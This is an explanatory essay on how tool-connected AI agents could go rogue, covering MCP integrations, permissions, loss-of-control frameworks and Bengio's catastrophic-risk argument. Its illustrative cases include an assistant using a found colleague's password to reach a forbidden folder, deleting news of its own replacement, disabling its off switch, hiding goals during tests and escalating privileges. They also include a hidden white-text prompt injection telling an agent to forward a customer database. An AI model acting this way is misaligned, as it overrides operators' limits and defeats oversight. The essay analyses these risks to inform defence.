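# How AI agents connected to data, APIs and other software could go rogue, by accident or by malice

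## What AI agents are and what it means for one to go rogue

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) chooses and carries out a series of actions, with little or no human input between actions. A chatbot alone only produces text. It can explain how to move a meeting, but *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) points out that the user then has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. An agent does these things itself, because someone has connected the model to other software.

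The idea of an agent is older than language models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, starts from the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings' definition of an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. According to the survey, an agent interacts with its environment in a continuing loop. This distinguishes it from a model that answers one question and from an automation script, which runs the same steps whatever happens along the way.

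An AI agent is software that can take actions, and people now commonly call one "rogue" when it acts wrongly. They use the word both for an assistant that sends an email nobody asked for and for a machine that endangers humanity.

### The loop

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Google on how to restrain agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which an ordinary program called the harness surrounds the language model. At each step, the harness gives the model the task and a record of everything so far. The model either asks to use a particular tool or declares the task finished. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and repeats the process.

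For example, a small firm might connect an AI office assistant to a mailbox, a shared drive and a customer database. A manager types, "Reply to this week's renewal requests and attach the right price list." The model first requests a search of the mailbox, which returns four messages. It then requests the first sender's database entry, which shows that this customer has a discount contract, so the standard price list would be wrong. It searches the drive for the discount list, finds two versions, picks the newer one, and uses the mail tool to send a reply with that file attached. Then it starts on the second message.

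Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. The model checked the discount list because of something it read at the second step, and a fixed script would have sent the wrong prices. But the model also chose between two versions of a file, and the manager may never learn that there was a choice. The record the model works from also mixes the manager's instruction with text that strangers sent to the mailbox.

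How long the loop runs without a person depends on the settings. For this reason, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates an agent's autonomy from its tools. With the same tools, the firm could require the manager's approval for every outgoing email or let the assistant work through the whole mailbox overnight.

### Tools, credentials and connections

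A tool is a function that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Stein sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools fetch data (search the mailbox), reasoning tools analyse it (compare two price lists), and action tools change something (send the email, edit the database entry). Tools also differ in how much they let the agent do. A tool that only looks up customers is narrow, while one that controls a web browser is general because the agent can use it to reach whatever a person could reach by clicking.

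Most tools work through an API, an interface through which one program asks another for data or actions. The mail service has an API that accepts requests such as "list unread messages", but only if they arrive with a valid credential (a password, key or token that identifies the account). An agent therefore needs both a tool and a credential. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach the files in a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool that the user has enabled, a browser tool plus the user's login details, or a tool that runs code plus API tokens. An integration is a connection that supplies both the tools and the credentials for one outside service. The office assistant has three integrations.

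Developers used to build each such connection by hand. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the 2024 announcement of the standard that now dominates, presented it as a way to avoid writing custom code for every new data source. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whoever runs a service can publish an MCP server, a small program that offers the service's tools in a standard form, and any application that follows the protocol can use them. The MCP project's introduction compares the protocol to a USB-C port. In the July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that can run many clients side by side. The office assistant might therefore have one client for the mail server, one for the drive and one for the database. Adding a fourth integration would take little work, since it would only require one more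 server. The standard specifies how an agent calls a tool, but the person who connects the tools still chooses which tools and credentials the agent gets.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's action space is the set of all actions that its tools and credentials make possible. Its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task and limits, usually allows only some of them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the same distinction between "affordances" and "permissions". An agent may have technical access to a social media site without permission to post there. It may also have permission to post but no way to reach the site.

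An operator can withhold permission from an agent in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a firm wants its assistant to look up customers but never change their records. It can give the assistant a full-access credential and instruct it not to edit records, or it can issue a read-only credential. If it relies on the instruction, changing or deleting records remains in the assistant's action space, the set of actions it can carry out, and only the model's compliance prevents it. A read-only credential makes the database reject any such request, whatever the model has read or concluded. For agents, an unauthorised action is one that the agent can carry out but the operator has not allowed, so it can happen only where the agent's action space extends beyond its authority.

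Authority is also harder to write down than this example suggests, because it changes with the task. Tiffany and colleagues describe an agent with a tool that sends money. Using the tool is authorised if a user asks the agent to refund whoever paid her last week, but it is theft if she asked only for a summary of her inbox. A list of permitted tools cannot distinguish these requests, and even for the refund it would let the agent pay any sum to any account. The right payee and amount are not known until the agent has read the transaction history.

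Some tasks have no clear limits. If the manager tells the assistant to "tidy up the customer database", she may not have considered whether that authorises it to delete what look like duplicates. Tiffany and colleagues accept that a vague request yields a wide policy, which may let harmful actions through. They also leave out cases where the user asks for the wrong thing. An agent that deletes the wrong file because its user named the wrong file has stayed within its task.

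### Two senses of "rogue"

Google's 2025 approach to agent security uses "rogue actions" for actions that are unintended, harmful or against policy. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for firms that deploy agents, has a similar entry for operations that don't match the user's intent, and it expressly includes accidents. The security foundation OWASP (2025) is stricter. Its list of ten agent risks includes "Rogue Agents", an entry about misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. An accidental error would count under Google's definition but probably not under OWASP's. Both definitions describe an agent that does things its operator has not allowed, which is the weak sense of "rogue" used in computer security.

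The strong sense of "rogue" comes from the debate about catastrophic risk. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". A system can meet this definition before it has harmed anyone, because the definition is about what the system is able to do and what its goals don't rule out. Bengio wrote at the time that AI systems this dangerous did not yet exist.

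A system can be rogue in one sense without being rogue in the other. An office assistant that emails a customer without permission is rogue in the weak sense but poses no danger to humanity. In the simplest scenario in Bengio's essay, a person deliberately builds a powerful AI and tells it to kill. That system would be rogue in the strong sense even though it did what its operator asked and exceeded no authority. A definition based only on disobedience would therefore leave out some of the worst cases, and one based only on catastrophe would leave out nearly everything that a firm with an office assistant has to worry about.

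### Degrees of loss of control

Regulators use the term "loss of control", which can also cover both minor and serious failures. Stix and colleagues compare two influential definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, the Code's wording could cover an assistant that ignores a single instruction, which the Safety Report's wording excludes.

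Their answer is to grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds). This gives three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

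A deviation becomes a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure that Stix and colleagues adapted from a threshold in a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. If the office assistant wiped the customer database, the firm could revoke its credential within minutes. The incident would be a deviation even if the records were never recovered, because persistence here concerns stopping the harm, not repairing it.

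Stix and colleagues also argue that deviation should not count as loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate. Eight of the 12 were bounded, four ended in extinction, and none was only a deviation. This is good evidence of how writers on the subject use the term but weaker evidence about the world, because people who write scenarios tend to write about disasters, and Stix and colleagues themselves allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something larger. For want of better data, the report also used the same economic estimate for both axes of its graph, so the graph cannot show an event that is severe but easy to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises bounded loss of control as high severity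 with low persistence, which is milder than the original description. The three degrees are useful only as a rough vocabulary.

Uuk and colleagues also use the Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system evades human oversight or works against it. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow them, which can happen without any system breaking a rule.

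### Five routes

An agent can come to do harm in at least five ways, and the office assistant can illustrate all of them.

An AI agent can make a mistake while pursuing the same aim as the manager using it. For example, when two customers have the same surname, it might overwrite the wrong customer's entry.

An AI agent can go rogue by breaking the limits set for it to complete its task. For example, a manager might ask an AI assistant to send a customer the correct prices when the price list is in a folder the assistant isn't allowed to open. The assistant finds a colleague's password in an old email, uses it to open the folder, and sends the prices. The manager wanted the prices sent, but she would have forbidden this method.

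An agent can have a goal that conflicts with what its developer or operator intends, which is misalignment in the full sense. For example, the assistant reads that the firm plans to replace it next month and deletes the message before the manager sees it. It could do this without any wish to live, because staying on is useful for almost any goal that an agent has yet to finish. Researchers call staying on an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps with another. Uuk and colleagues list acquiring resources, self-preservation and resisting interference as the standard examples. This route can be hard to tell from the previous one, because a log records that the agent used a password or deleted a message, but the reason has to be inferred.

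A person can direct an agent to do harm. For example, the firm's owner tells the assistant to send every customer a false invoice, and it does. The operator is still in control, as with Bengio's deliberate builder, but other people are harmed.

Finally, an outsider can hijack the assistant through prompt injection, which exploits the mixed record described above. One of the renewal emails might contain an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, to forward the customer database to an outside address. The attack works if the model treats that instruction as coming from its operator.

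The security company Trend Micro published a coarser classification in 2024 that divides rogue AI into accidental, subverted and malicious. Its subverted category closely matches hijacking. Its malicious category is narrower than the one above, because it covers attackers who install an AI on other people's computers but not owners who misuse their own. The accidental category, by contrast, is too broad. Trend Micro first attributed accidents to human error, misconfiguration and the limits of the technology, but in a follow-up on agents it also named deception by the model as a possible cause. The category therefore includes both an assistant that confuses two surnames and one that hides a message from its manager, although better testing might fix the first problem and would not obviously fix the second.

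Stein argues that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and that the agent's tools determine whether the misbehaviour becomes a harmful action. An assistant with no action tools could still mislead the manager, but it could not overwrite an entry or send the database to a stranger. The firm can therefore limit the harm from mistakes, overreach, conflicting goals and hijacking by restricting the assistant's tools in advance. A malicious operator, however, chooses his agent's tools himself, so limits on its access have to come from the company that supplies the model, the services the agent connects to, or the law.

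## The argument that capable, autonomous AI could turn against people

The argument that an agent could endanger people in general, and so be rogue in the strong sense, is about systems far more capable than the office assistant. Bengio gave a short version of the argument in his May 2023 essay. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

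He starts from two hypotheses: people can build machines as intelligent as humans, and such machines would go on to surpass humans. He then makes three claims. People could build a superintelligent system (one smarter than humans across the board) that pursues goals on its own. Such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals reliably ruled that out. And people could build one whose goals don't rule it out. The rest of the essay discusses how this might happen through malice, by accident or under competitive pressure.

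### Machines that match people and then surpass them

Bengio thinks human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because the brain is a biological machine. He argues that anyone who disagrees must either believe that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism, the view that intelligence and even consciousness consist of computations that could run on other hardware. Only the abilities to plan, write programs and persuade people matter for the danger, so his argument doesn't need the claim about consciousness. A philosopher can doubt that a computer could ever be conscious and still accept that it could have those abilities.

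The hypothesis also includes no date. A month after the essay, Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that his 95% confidence interval for superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years, and that he hoped it would take decades.

The second hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because computers have other advantages. A program can copy itself onto every computer it can access, and the copies can pool what they learn. It can also read far more than a person can. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had absorbed a large part of the internet's text in a few months, which would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes.

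Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains some ways of learning that AI systems still lack. This is a reason to doubt how soon anyone will build a machine that learns as well as a person, though it doesn't undermine the second hypothesis, which assumes such a machine already exists. Copying also helps more with some tasks than others. A thousand copies of an AI can read a thousand papers at once, but they can't finish a six-month drug trial in an afternoon. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect AI abilities to be similarly uneven. AI systems already beat everyone at Go but are worse than people at other things, so the risk may rise steadily as particular abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, improve.

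### From autonomy to danger

The essay defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, which may be subgoals of a goal that a person supplied, and tries to achieve them. This definition is broad enough that the office assistant partly meets it when it looks for a discount list to answer an email. Bengio considers the most dangerous case to be an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce.

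He argues that people could build a superintelligent entity of this kind because they already know how to train goal-directed systems and lack only the superintelligence. They train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns a reward. When he wrote, language models had "little or no agency", but he pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompted a language model for the next step and then carried it out. That limitation has since gone, and by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents.

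Bengio next claims that such a system is potentially rogue if its goals don't strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. In his example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population because humans are the main obstacle and nobody had specified clearly enough what counted as harm.

This claim follows almost entirely from the definitions, since a system smarter than everyone could behave catastrophically unless something guarantees otherwise. A system can be "potentially rogue" in Bengio's sense without ever hurting anyone, so the claim gives no indication of how likely harm is, as Bengio acknowledges.

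The last claim, that someone could build a potentially rogue AI once the principles of superintelligence are known, is also easy to accept. After two decades of research on alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend), nobody can guarantee safe goals, so a builder could fail to achieve them. Bengio acknowledges that people won't necessarily build something just because they could. Any reason to expect a rogue AI therefore has to come from the three routes he describes next.

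### Someone builds one on purpose

Bengio thinks the fastest route to an AI that turns against people is a person with the right skills who wants to kill a great many of them. Hatred, delusion and psychosis already give a few people the motive, but a lack of means mostly stops them. A nuclear weapon requires rare material and a great deal of money, and it destroys one city or region. Software is easier to get, and a user can instruct a language model in plain English. Users found ways around ChatGPT's rules within months of its release, and anyone can download an open model, which may leave nobody to enforce rules. Someone had already told an agent called ChaosGPT, as a joke, to destroy humanity.

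The step from "could" to "will" is most convincing here, because among enough people someone will almost certainly try. Suppose a million people can use a dangerous system and one in ten thousand would turn it against humanity. That is about a hundred people, so an attempt is practically certain. If only a thousand people have access, the chance that even one of them would do so falls to about 10%. Bengio suggests that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost as much. In this invented example, it cuts the risk of an attempt only about tenfold, because the original million included about a hundred such people and an attempt needs only one. His estimate is right only if misuse was already unlikely before the restriction.

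However, someone who gives an AI system a murderous goal can cause a catastrophe only if the system is capable enough to carry it out. The first superintelligent system would probably belong to a company or government that had spent a great deal of money on it. The risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe this way therefore depends heavily on how quickly the most capable systems become cheap and widely available, and on whether their owners can keep them from being stolen.

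### Harmful means to a harmless goal

The second route doesn't require malice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot told to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot succeeds 90% of the time if it keeps running, and that there is a 10% chance someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is then 81%. If it can disable the switch without making the task harder, its chance rises to 90%. A robot that always takes the action most likely to get the coffee will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Money, computing power and knowledge of its surroundings would also improve its chances. Bengio and colleagues call such instrumental goals "convergent" because they would be useful to agents with very different final goals.

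The result holds only if the robot can work out that someone may switch it off, has some way of preventing this, and has a goal that gives no weight to leaving the switch alone. If tampering would alert the owner and lower the robot's chance of success by more than nine percentage points, then by the same calculation the robot should leave the switch as it is.

Self-preservation and power-seeking help with some goals far more than others. The calculation therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Bengio and colleagues make, that these subgoals are likely to emerge whatever goal an agent starts with. A robot fetching coffee gains little from an extra bank account, but an agent told to make as much money as possible and left unchecked for a month could use every extra account, computer and day of running time it could get. Ambitious goals and light supervision are therefore the combination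 to worry about, and both are attractive to businesses.

Experiments with simpler systems show that training can teach an agent useful subgoals that it was never directly rewarded for. OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden. The hiders learned to build shelters out of objects in the simulated room. The result is weak evidence of power-seeking, since moving the objects was a legitimate part of the game.

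A system whose training repeatedly pairs extra resources with reward might also come to seek resources for their own sake, much as people who first want money for what it buys sometimes come to want the money itself. This possibility is more speculative than the coffee example.

An agent determined to stay switched on could avoid harming anyone by doing useful work in return for being left alone, much as employees and employers cooperate, but Bengio and colleagues argue that such bargains last only while neither side can be sure of winning a fight. People might eventually have nothing to offer a superintelligent agent and no way to stop it, and its surest protection against being switched off would then be to disable anyone who could do it. Until then, an agent whose goals conflicted with people's would do best to behave well and hide those goals. If that is right, good behaviour in tests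 is only weak evidence of good goals. However, the argument about bargaining relies on analogies with rival nations and invasive species, and an AI system that people designed and trained may not resemble either.

### Whether imperfect goals are enough

This argument rests largely on Bengio's claim that people can't give an agent exactly the goals they intend, including a willingness to be switched off. In his testimony he compared setting a goal to writing a contract. The customer can't list every circumstance, so the supplier can keep to the letter of the contract while ignoring its purpose. His essay makes a similar point about corporations. Society tells them to maximise profit within the law as a rough substitute for providing useful goods, but some of them pollute, pay the fine and lobby for weaker laws.

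The comparison leaves a gap. A supplier exploits a loophole because it has an interest of its own, namely profit. An AI system has no such interest unless its training or its instructions produce one. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this could happen:

- **Goal misspecification:** the developers reward the wrong thing, or describe the right thing too loosely. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than it could have by following the course.
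- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the developers reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Nobody notices until conditions change and the two goals call for different actions.

Imperfect goals therefore lead to some misalignment almost by definition, but not necessarily to catastrophe. The boat did no damage outside its game, and most badly written contracts never ruin anyone. Bengio argues that slight misalignment can do more harm as the agent becomes more powerful relative to the people overseeing it, an effect he calls amplification. A large corporation, for example, finds more loopholes than a small one and can sometimes get the law changed.

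A critic might answer that a superintelligent system would understand what people meant. Bengio replies, correctly, that a system can understand what people want without doing it, just as the supplier in his comparison may know what the customer had in mind and still not provide it. But the critic has a point too, because the boat-racing program had no notion of what a race was for, whereas a language model usually acts on the obvious meaning of a loosely worded request. Whether systems much more capable than their overseers would do the same is an empirical question that these examples can't settle.

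Bengio's case for caution doesn't depend on the pessimistic answer. In his testimony, he observed that people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them. This works tolerably well for tax law, but he thought people might get only a few chances with a superhuman system.

### Competition that favours autonomy

The third route is natural selection, which requires neither a malicious builder nor a particular mistake. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that it operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions well enough, because developers build many variants, base new systems on the successful ones and copy their rivals. Bengio expects this process to favour autonomy, because a system that can act for itself gets more done and learns faster. If survival became a system's dominant goal, perhaps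 without anyone noticing, the result would be a powerful and potentially rogue AI.

Competition can push companies to give AI agents more autonomy. A firm that requires a manager's approval for every email its assistant sends will answer customers more slowly than a rival that lets its assistant run all night without approval. If the rival wins customers, the first firm has a reason to drop the approvals, and the companies that sell assistants have a reason to build ones that need fewer. Constraints on an agent's behavior can also be a handicap, because an agent that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught.

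However, buyers also care about reliability. A firm whose assistant wipes its customer database will look for a different assistant, so competition gives developers a reason to prevent failures that hurt buyers. It gives them much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. An agent that works well every day but has a small chance of contributing to a disaster would still look like a very good product. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that fall on people other than the buyer, or that stay hidden until after the buyer depends on the agent.

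Besides commercial rivalry, Bengio and colleagues point to military rivalry between countries and to motivated reasoning, since people who profit from a technology are inclined to think it safe. People also sometimes go ahead despite knowing of a risk. In his FAQ, Bengio recalls that Manhattan Project scientists carried out the first atomic test in 1945 despite some uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

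Of the three routes, this one best explains why many organisations would build highly autonomous systems. It explains less well why those systems would turn on people, and for that it relies on the argument about instrumental goals. It also depends on what the competition rewards, which regulation and treaties can change. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of the race.

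### Intelligence, goals and the means to act

The 2025 paper is more specific than the essay about what makes a system dangerous. Bengio and colleagues name three properties, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, much as in the Apollo Research report. In the paper's terms, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no affordances.

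Their central claim is that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers of loss of control, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers.

The office assistant has all three properties to some degree. Its intelligence comes from its language model. A model trained only to predict text has no goals in the paper's sense, but further training to follow instructions gives it some, and so does a harness that shows it the manager's task at every step. Its affordances come from its integrations. This access is the only one of the three properties that most operators directly control. The firm that deploys the assistant decides on every integration, but has little say over how intelligent the model is or what its training has made it pursue.

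In his testimony, Bengio asked the senators to imagine that someone gave internet access and a bank account to a computer with superhuman programming and hacking skills. He argued that nobody could be sure it wouldn't copy itself to other machines, earn money by fraud or trading, and pay people to do what it couldn't, though he didn't show that it would succeed at any of this. An ordinary integration can provide both an internet connection and a bank account.

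Even a tight limit on integrations does not make every system safe. A system with only a text window can still influence whoever reads the text, so Bengio regards "air gapping", or cutting a system off from every network, as a partial measure. Confining an agent to the internet also still leaves it able to do a lot, since the head of a large organisation can now do the whole job remotely.

The three properties are not independent. An agent that is good at hacking can obtain credentials that nobody gave it, and one that is good at persuasion can get a person to act on its behalf, so the access an operator grants is only a starting point. A read-only credential for the customer database is a firm barrier to an assistant of modest ability, but a weaker one to a system that can find a flaw in the database software or talk an administrator into issuing a credential with more access.

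Bengio and colleagues expect to restrict more than one property. Their proposed "Scientist AI" answers questions without pursuing goals and has sharply limited affordances. They also think that narrow agents, such as one that only drives a car, might be acceptably safe if both their knowledge and their actions stay within one field.

Affordances also depend on the surroundings. In a version of the testimony on his blog, Bengio defined an AI system's "scope of actions" partly by society's ability to prevent or limit the harm. For example, a payment credential is less dangerous if the bank calls the customer before making a large transfer.

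The three-property claim applies almost entirely to loss of control. An AI assistant doesn't need much intelligence to overwrite the wrong customer's record, and when a fraudster directs an agent, the harmful goal comes from the fraudster.

### Between a rogue system and a catastrophe

Even a superintelligent agent with harmful goals and plenty of access would still have to succeed against people. A reader objected that Bengio's argument was missing this step, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had summarised his essay in its newsletter. The reader argued that by the time anyone can build a superhuman rogue AI, other people will probably have AI systems that are as capable or nearly so. The rogue system would then have to defeat a humanity helped by those systems, rather than the humanity of 2023.

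The same reader suggested several ways to fill the gap. Alignment might be so hard that nobody has a powerful AI they can trust as a defender. Attack might be easier than defence. If destroying the world takes a collective IQ of 200 and protecting it takes 300, attackers would have a long head start. Or careful developers might stop at some agreed level of capability while a careless one carries on. Another commenter doubted there would be time to prepare, since an AI that improves AI could make progress very fast, and noted that a defender has to remain safe while an attacker doesn't.

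Bengio's FAQ does include the missing step. It invites readers to estimate the probability of four statements, all on the assumption that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately give it a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved.
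- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. They probably aren't, since both become more likely as more people get access to the system. If A, B and C each have an illustrative probability of 50%, the risk of catastrophe is about 19% when the defences have a 50% chance of working, and about 4% when they have a 90% chance. Two people who agree on everything in the May essay could therefore still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of five.

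Statement D doesn't fully answer the reader's objection, because it mentions only *existing* defences, and the objection was about the defences people will have by then. Bengio addresses it more directly elsewhere in the FAQ, where he agrees that safe AI systems could help against rogue ones by detecting new pathogens, fraud and computer attacks. But people would first have to make those systems safe, which is still an unsolved problem, and he would not trust them as the only protection. He also doubts that today's computer security would hold, because it developed against attacks that people write one at a time, and an AI could launch many different ones at once.

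He worries most about a sudden jump, in which one developer finds a better algorithm, runs it on the enormous computing resources already available and ends up with a system far ahead of every other. No comparable systems would then exist to defend against it. He accepts that society has a chance to adapt if several developers advance slowly and stay close together, and the reader's objection is strongest in that case.

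## How each integration enlarges what an agent can do

Bengio and colleagues think three properties make an AI system dangerous. The firm with the office assistant directly controls only one of them, the assistant's affordances, and every integration adds to these. How much danger an integration adds depends on how far its possible actions go beyond what the firm meant to allow.

### The unsafe set

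Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, express that difference as a subtraction. An agent's unsafe set contains the actions it can carry out at a given moment, minus the actions its operator has authorised:

U(s) = E(s) − A(s)

Here s is the current situation, E(s) is the set of actions the agent could execute in it, and A(s) is the set its operator allows.

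If the firm wants the assistant only to look up customers, a full-access database credential also lets it take unsafe actions, namely adding, editing and deleting records. A read-only credential prevents these actions.

Both sets change as the agent works. The assistant can't send out a confidential price list until it has found the file, so finding the file enlarges E(s). A(s) changes too. The firm may be happy for the assistant to email a customer, but not straight after copying another customer's discount into the draft.

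Ying and colleagues count a violation only if an unauthorised action changes something outside the agent and nothing stops the change. An attempted deletion that the database rejects doesn't count. They recorded no violations in tests where no unsafe action was executable, as their definition guarantees.

A firm could empty the unsafe set by authorising everything, and the assistant could then wipe the database without taking an unauthorised action. A small unsafe set is therefore reassuring only if someone has thought about what to authorise. The size of the set is also a poor measure of the danger. An assistant that can delete any one of 5,000 customer records has 5,000 possible actions, but a single transfer of the firm's whole bank balance could do more damage than all of them.

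### What one integration adds

Suppose customers often ask whether their payment has arrived, so the firm connects the assistant to its accounting service. The firm only wants the assistant to look up payments, but the integration may let it do much more.

It adds data. The ledger that shows the customer's payment may also show salaries and the bank details of every supplier.

An integration also adds actions, because developers usually publish tools in bundles. The MCP servers that Stein counted average about nine tools each. A server for the accounting service might include tools for issuing refunds, cancelling invoices and changing a supplier's account number, and the assistant gets all of them unless someone switches them off.

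The assistant also inherits the rights of whichever account the firm uses to connect it. If the manager signs in as herself, the assistant can do whatever she can do, including things she does once a year, such as creating a login for a new accountant. Such rights are especially risky because an agent can use them to obtain more rights. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that could use its ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials to give itself more resources or higher privileges. Less obviously, access to a mailbox can also lead to more rights, because many services send password-reset links by email. An agent that can read the mailbox and open links may be able to get into accounts that nobody connected to it.

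Finally, the accounting service gives the assistant another way to send information out of the firm, because invoices go to customers and usually have a free-text field. An assistant with no permission to send email could still put an employee's salary on an invoice.

A tool that takes an invoice number and returns only "paid" or "unpaid" would answer the customers' question and add almost nothing to the unsafe set. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs. But someone would have to build that tool, whereas the full accounting server already exists.

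### Three factors outside the model

Stix and colleagues base their advice for preventing loss of control on factors like these, which lie outside the model. They would have preferred to start from the model's capabilities and propensities (what it can do and what it tends to do), but they found that researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up each capability, and how much of each would be too much. Researchers also have no agreed way to assess several partial capabilities together.

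The evidence about what goes on inside models is still thin. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties, such as self-preservation and strategic deception, and judged the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial tests. They did not estimate how likely loss of control is.

An operator can act on the outside factors without waiting for researchers to settle these disputes. Two of the three, affordances and permissions, are roughly what an agent can do and what it may do. The third, deployment context, combines the job people give an AI system with the place where it does that job. Stix and colleagues compare two systems used in a military environment, one that transliterates old documents and one that helps to select targets. They call only the second system's context high-stakes.

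They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe harm and is likely to set off other failures, because the surroundings are complex or leave little time to react. Their examples include power grids, other critical infrastructure and AI research itself. A malfunction has worse consequences in such a context, but isn't necessarily more likely.

An agent's context can change while its tools stay the same. If the firm begins to supply hospitals, its assistant could use the same email tool to delay a delivery that patients depend on. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* similarly compares an agent on a corporate laptop with the same agent on a personal phone, where it would have access to different data and the stakes would differ.

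A model's affordances determine how much of its ability it can use, so a developer can't fully establish how dangerous an agent will be by testing the model before release. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that users connect new tools and services after release, and that two agents built on the same underlying system can have different tools.

Stix and colleagues concede two weaknesses in their approach. Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful, so companies and governments will have more and more reason to relax the restrictions as AI systems improve. A much more advanced system might also get around the restrictions, as it might get around a read-only credential. Their framework therefore suits today's agents better than the superintelligent ones in Bengio's argument.

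### What developers are connecting to agents

Stein's census of MCP tools gives some idea of how quickly the range of actions available to agents is growing. Stein searched GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, partly with a language model, left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, which developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026.

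The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. People with graduate degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein took download figures from two public software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
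|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but users mostly download the ones that act. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50%. The two trends overlap heavily, because 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act.

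General-purpose tools make it much harder to determine which actions are unsafe. A firm can list everything a payment-lookup tool might do, but nobody can do the same for a browser, because the list would include whatever any website lets a visitor do. Stein similarly contrasts a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, whose purpose and risk are obvious, with a browser, which can download either the file a user needs or malware.

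Most of this activity is in programming. Software and IT account for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads, so the census describes programmers' agents much better than office assistants. Business, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools and 5% of server downloads. But Stein found that the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

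Stein identifies five changes that widen the action space:

- from tools that read to tools that act
- from constrained environments, such as one company's API, to open ones, such as the web
- from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones
- from small-scale use to use across many kinds of work and many countries
- from tools that people write to tools that AI systems help to write

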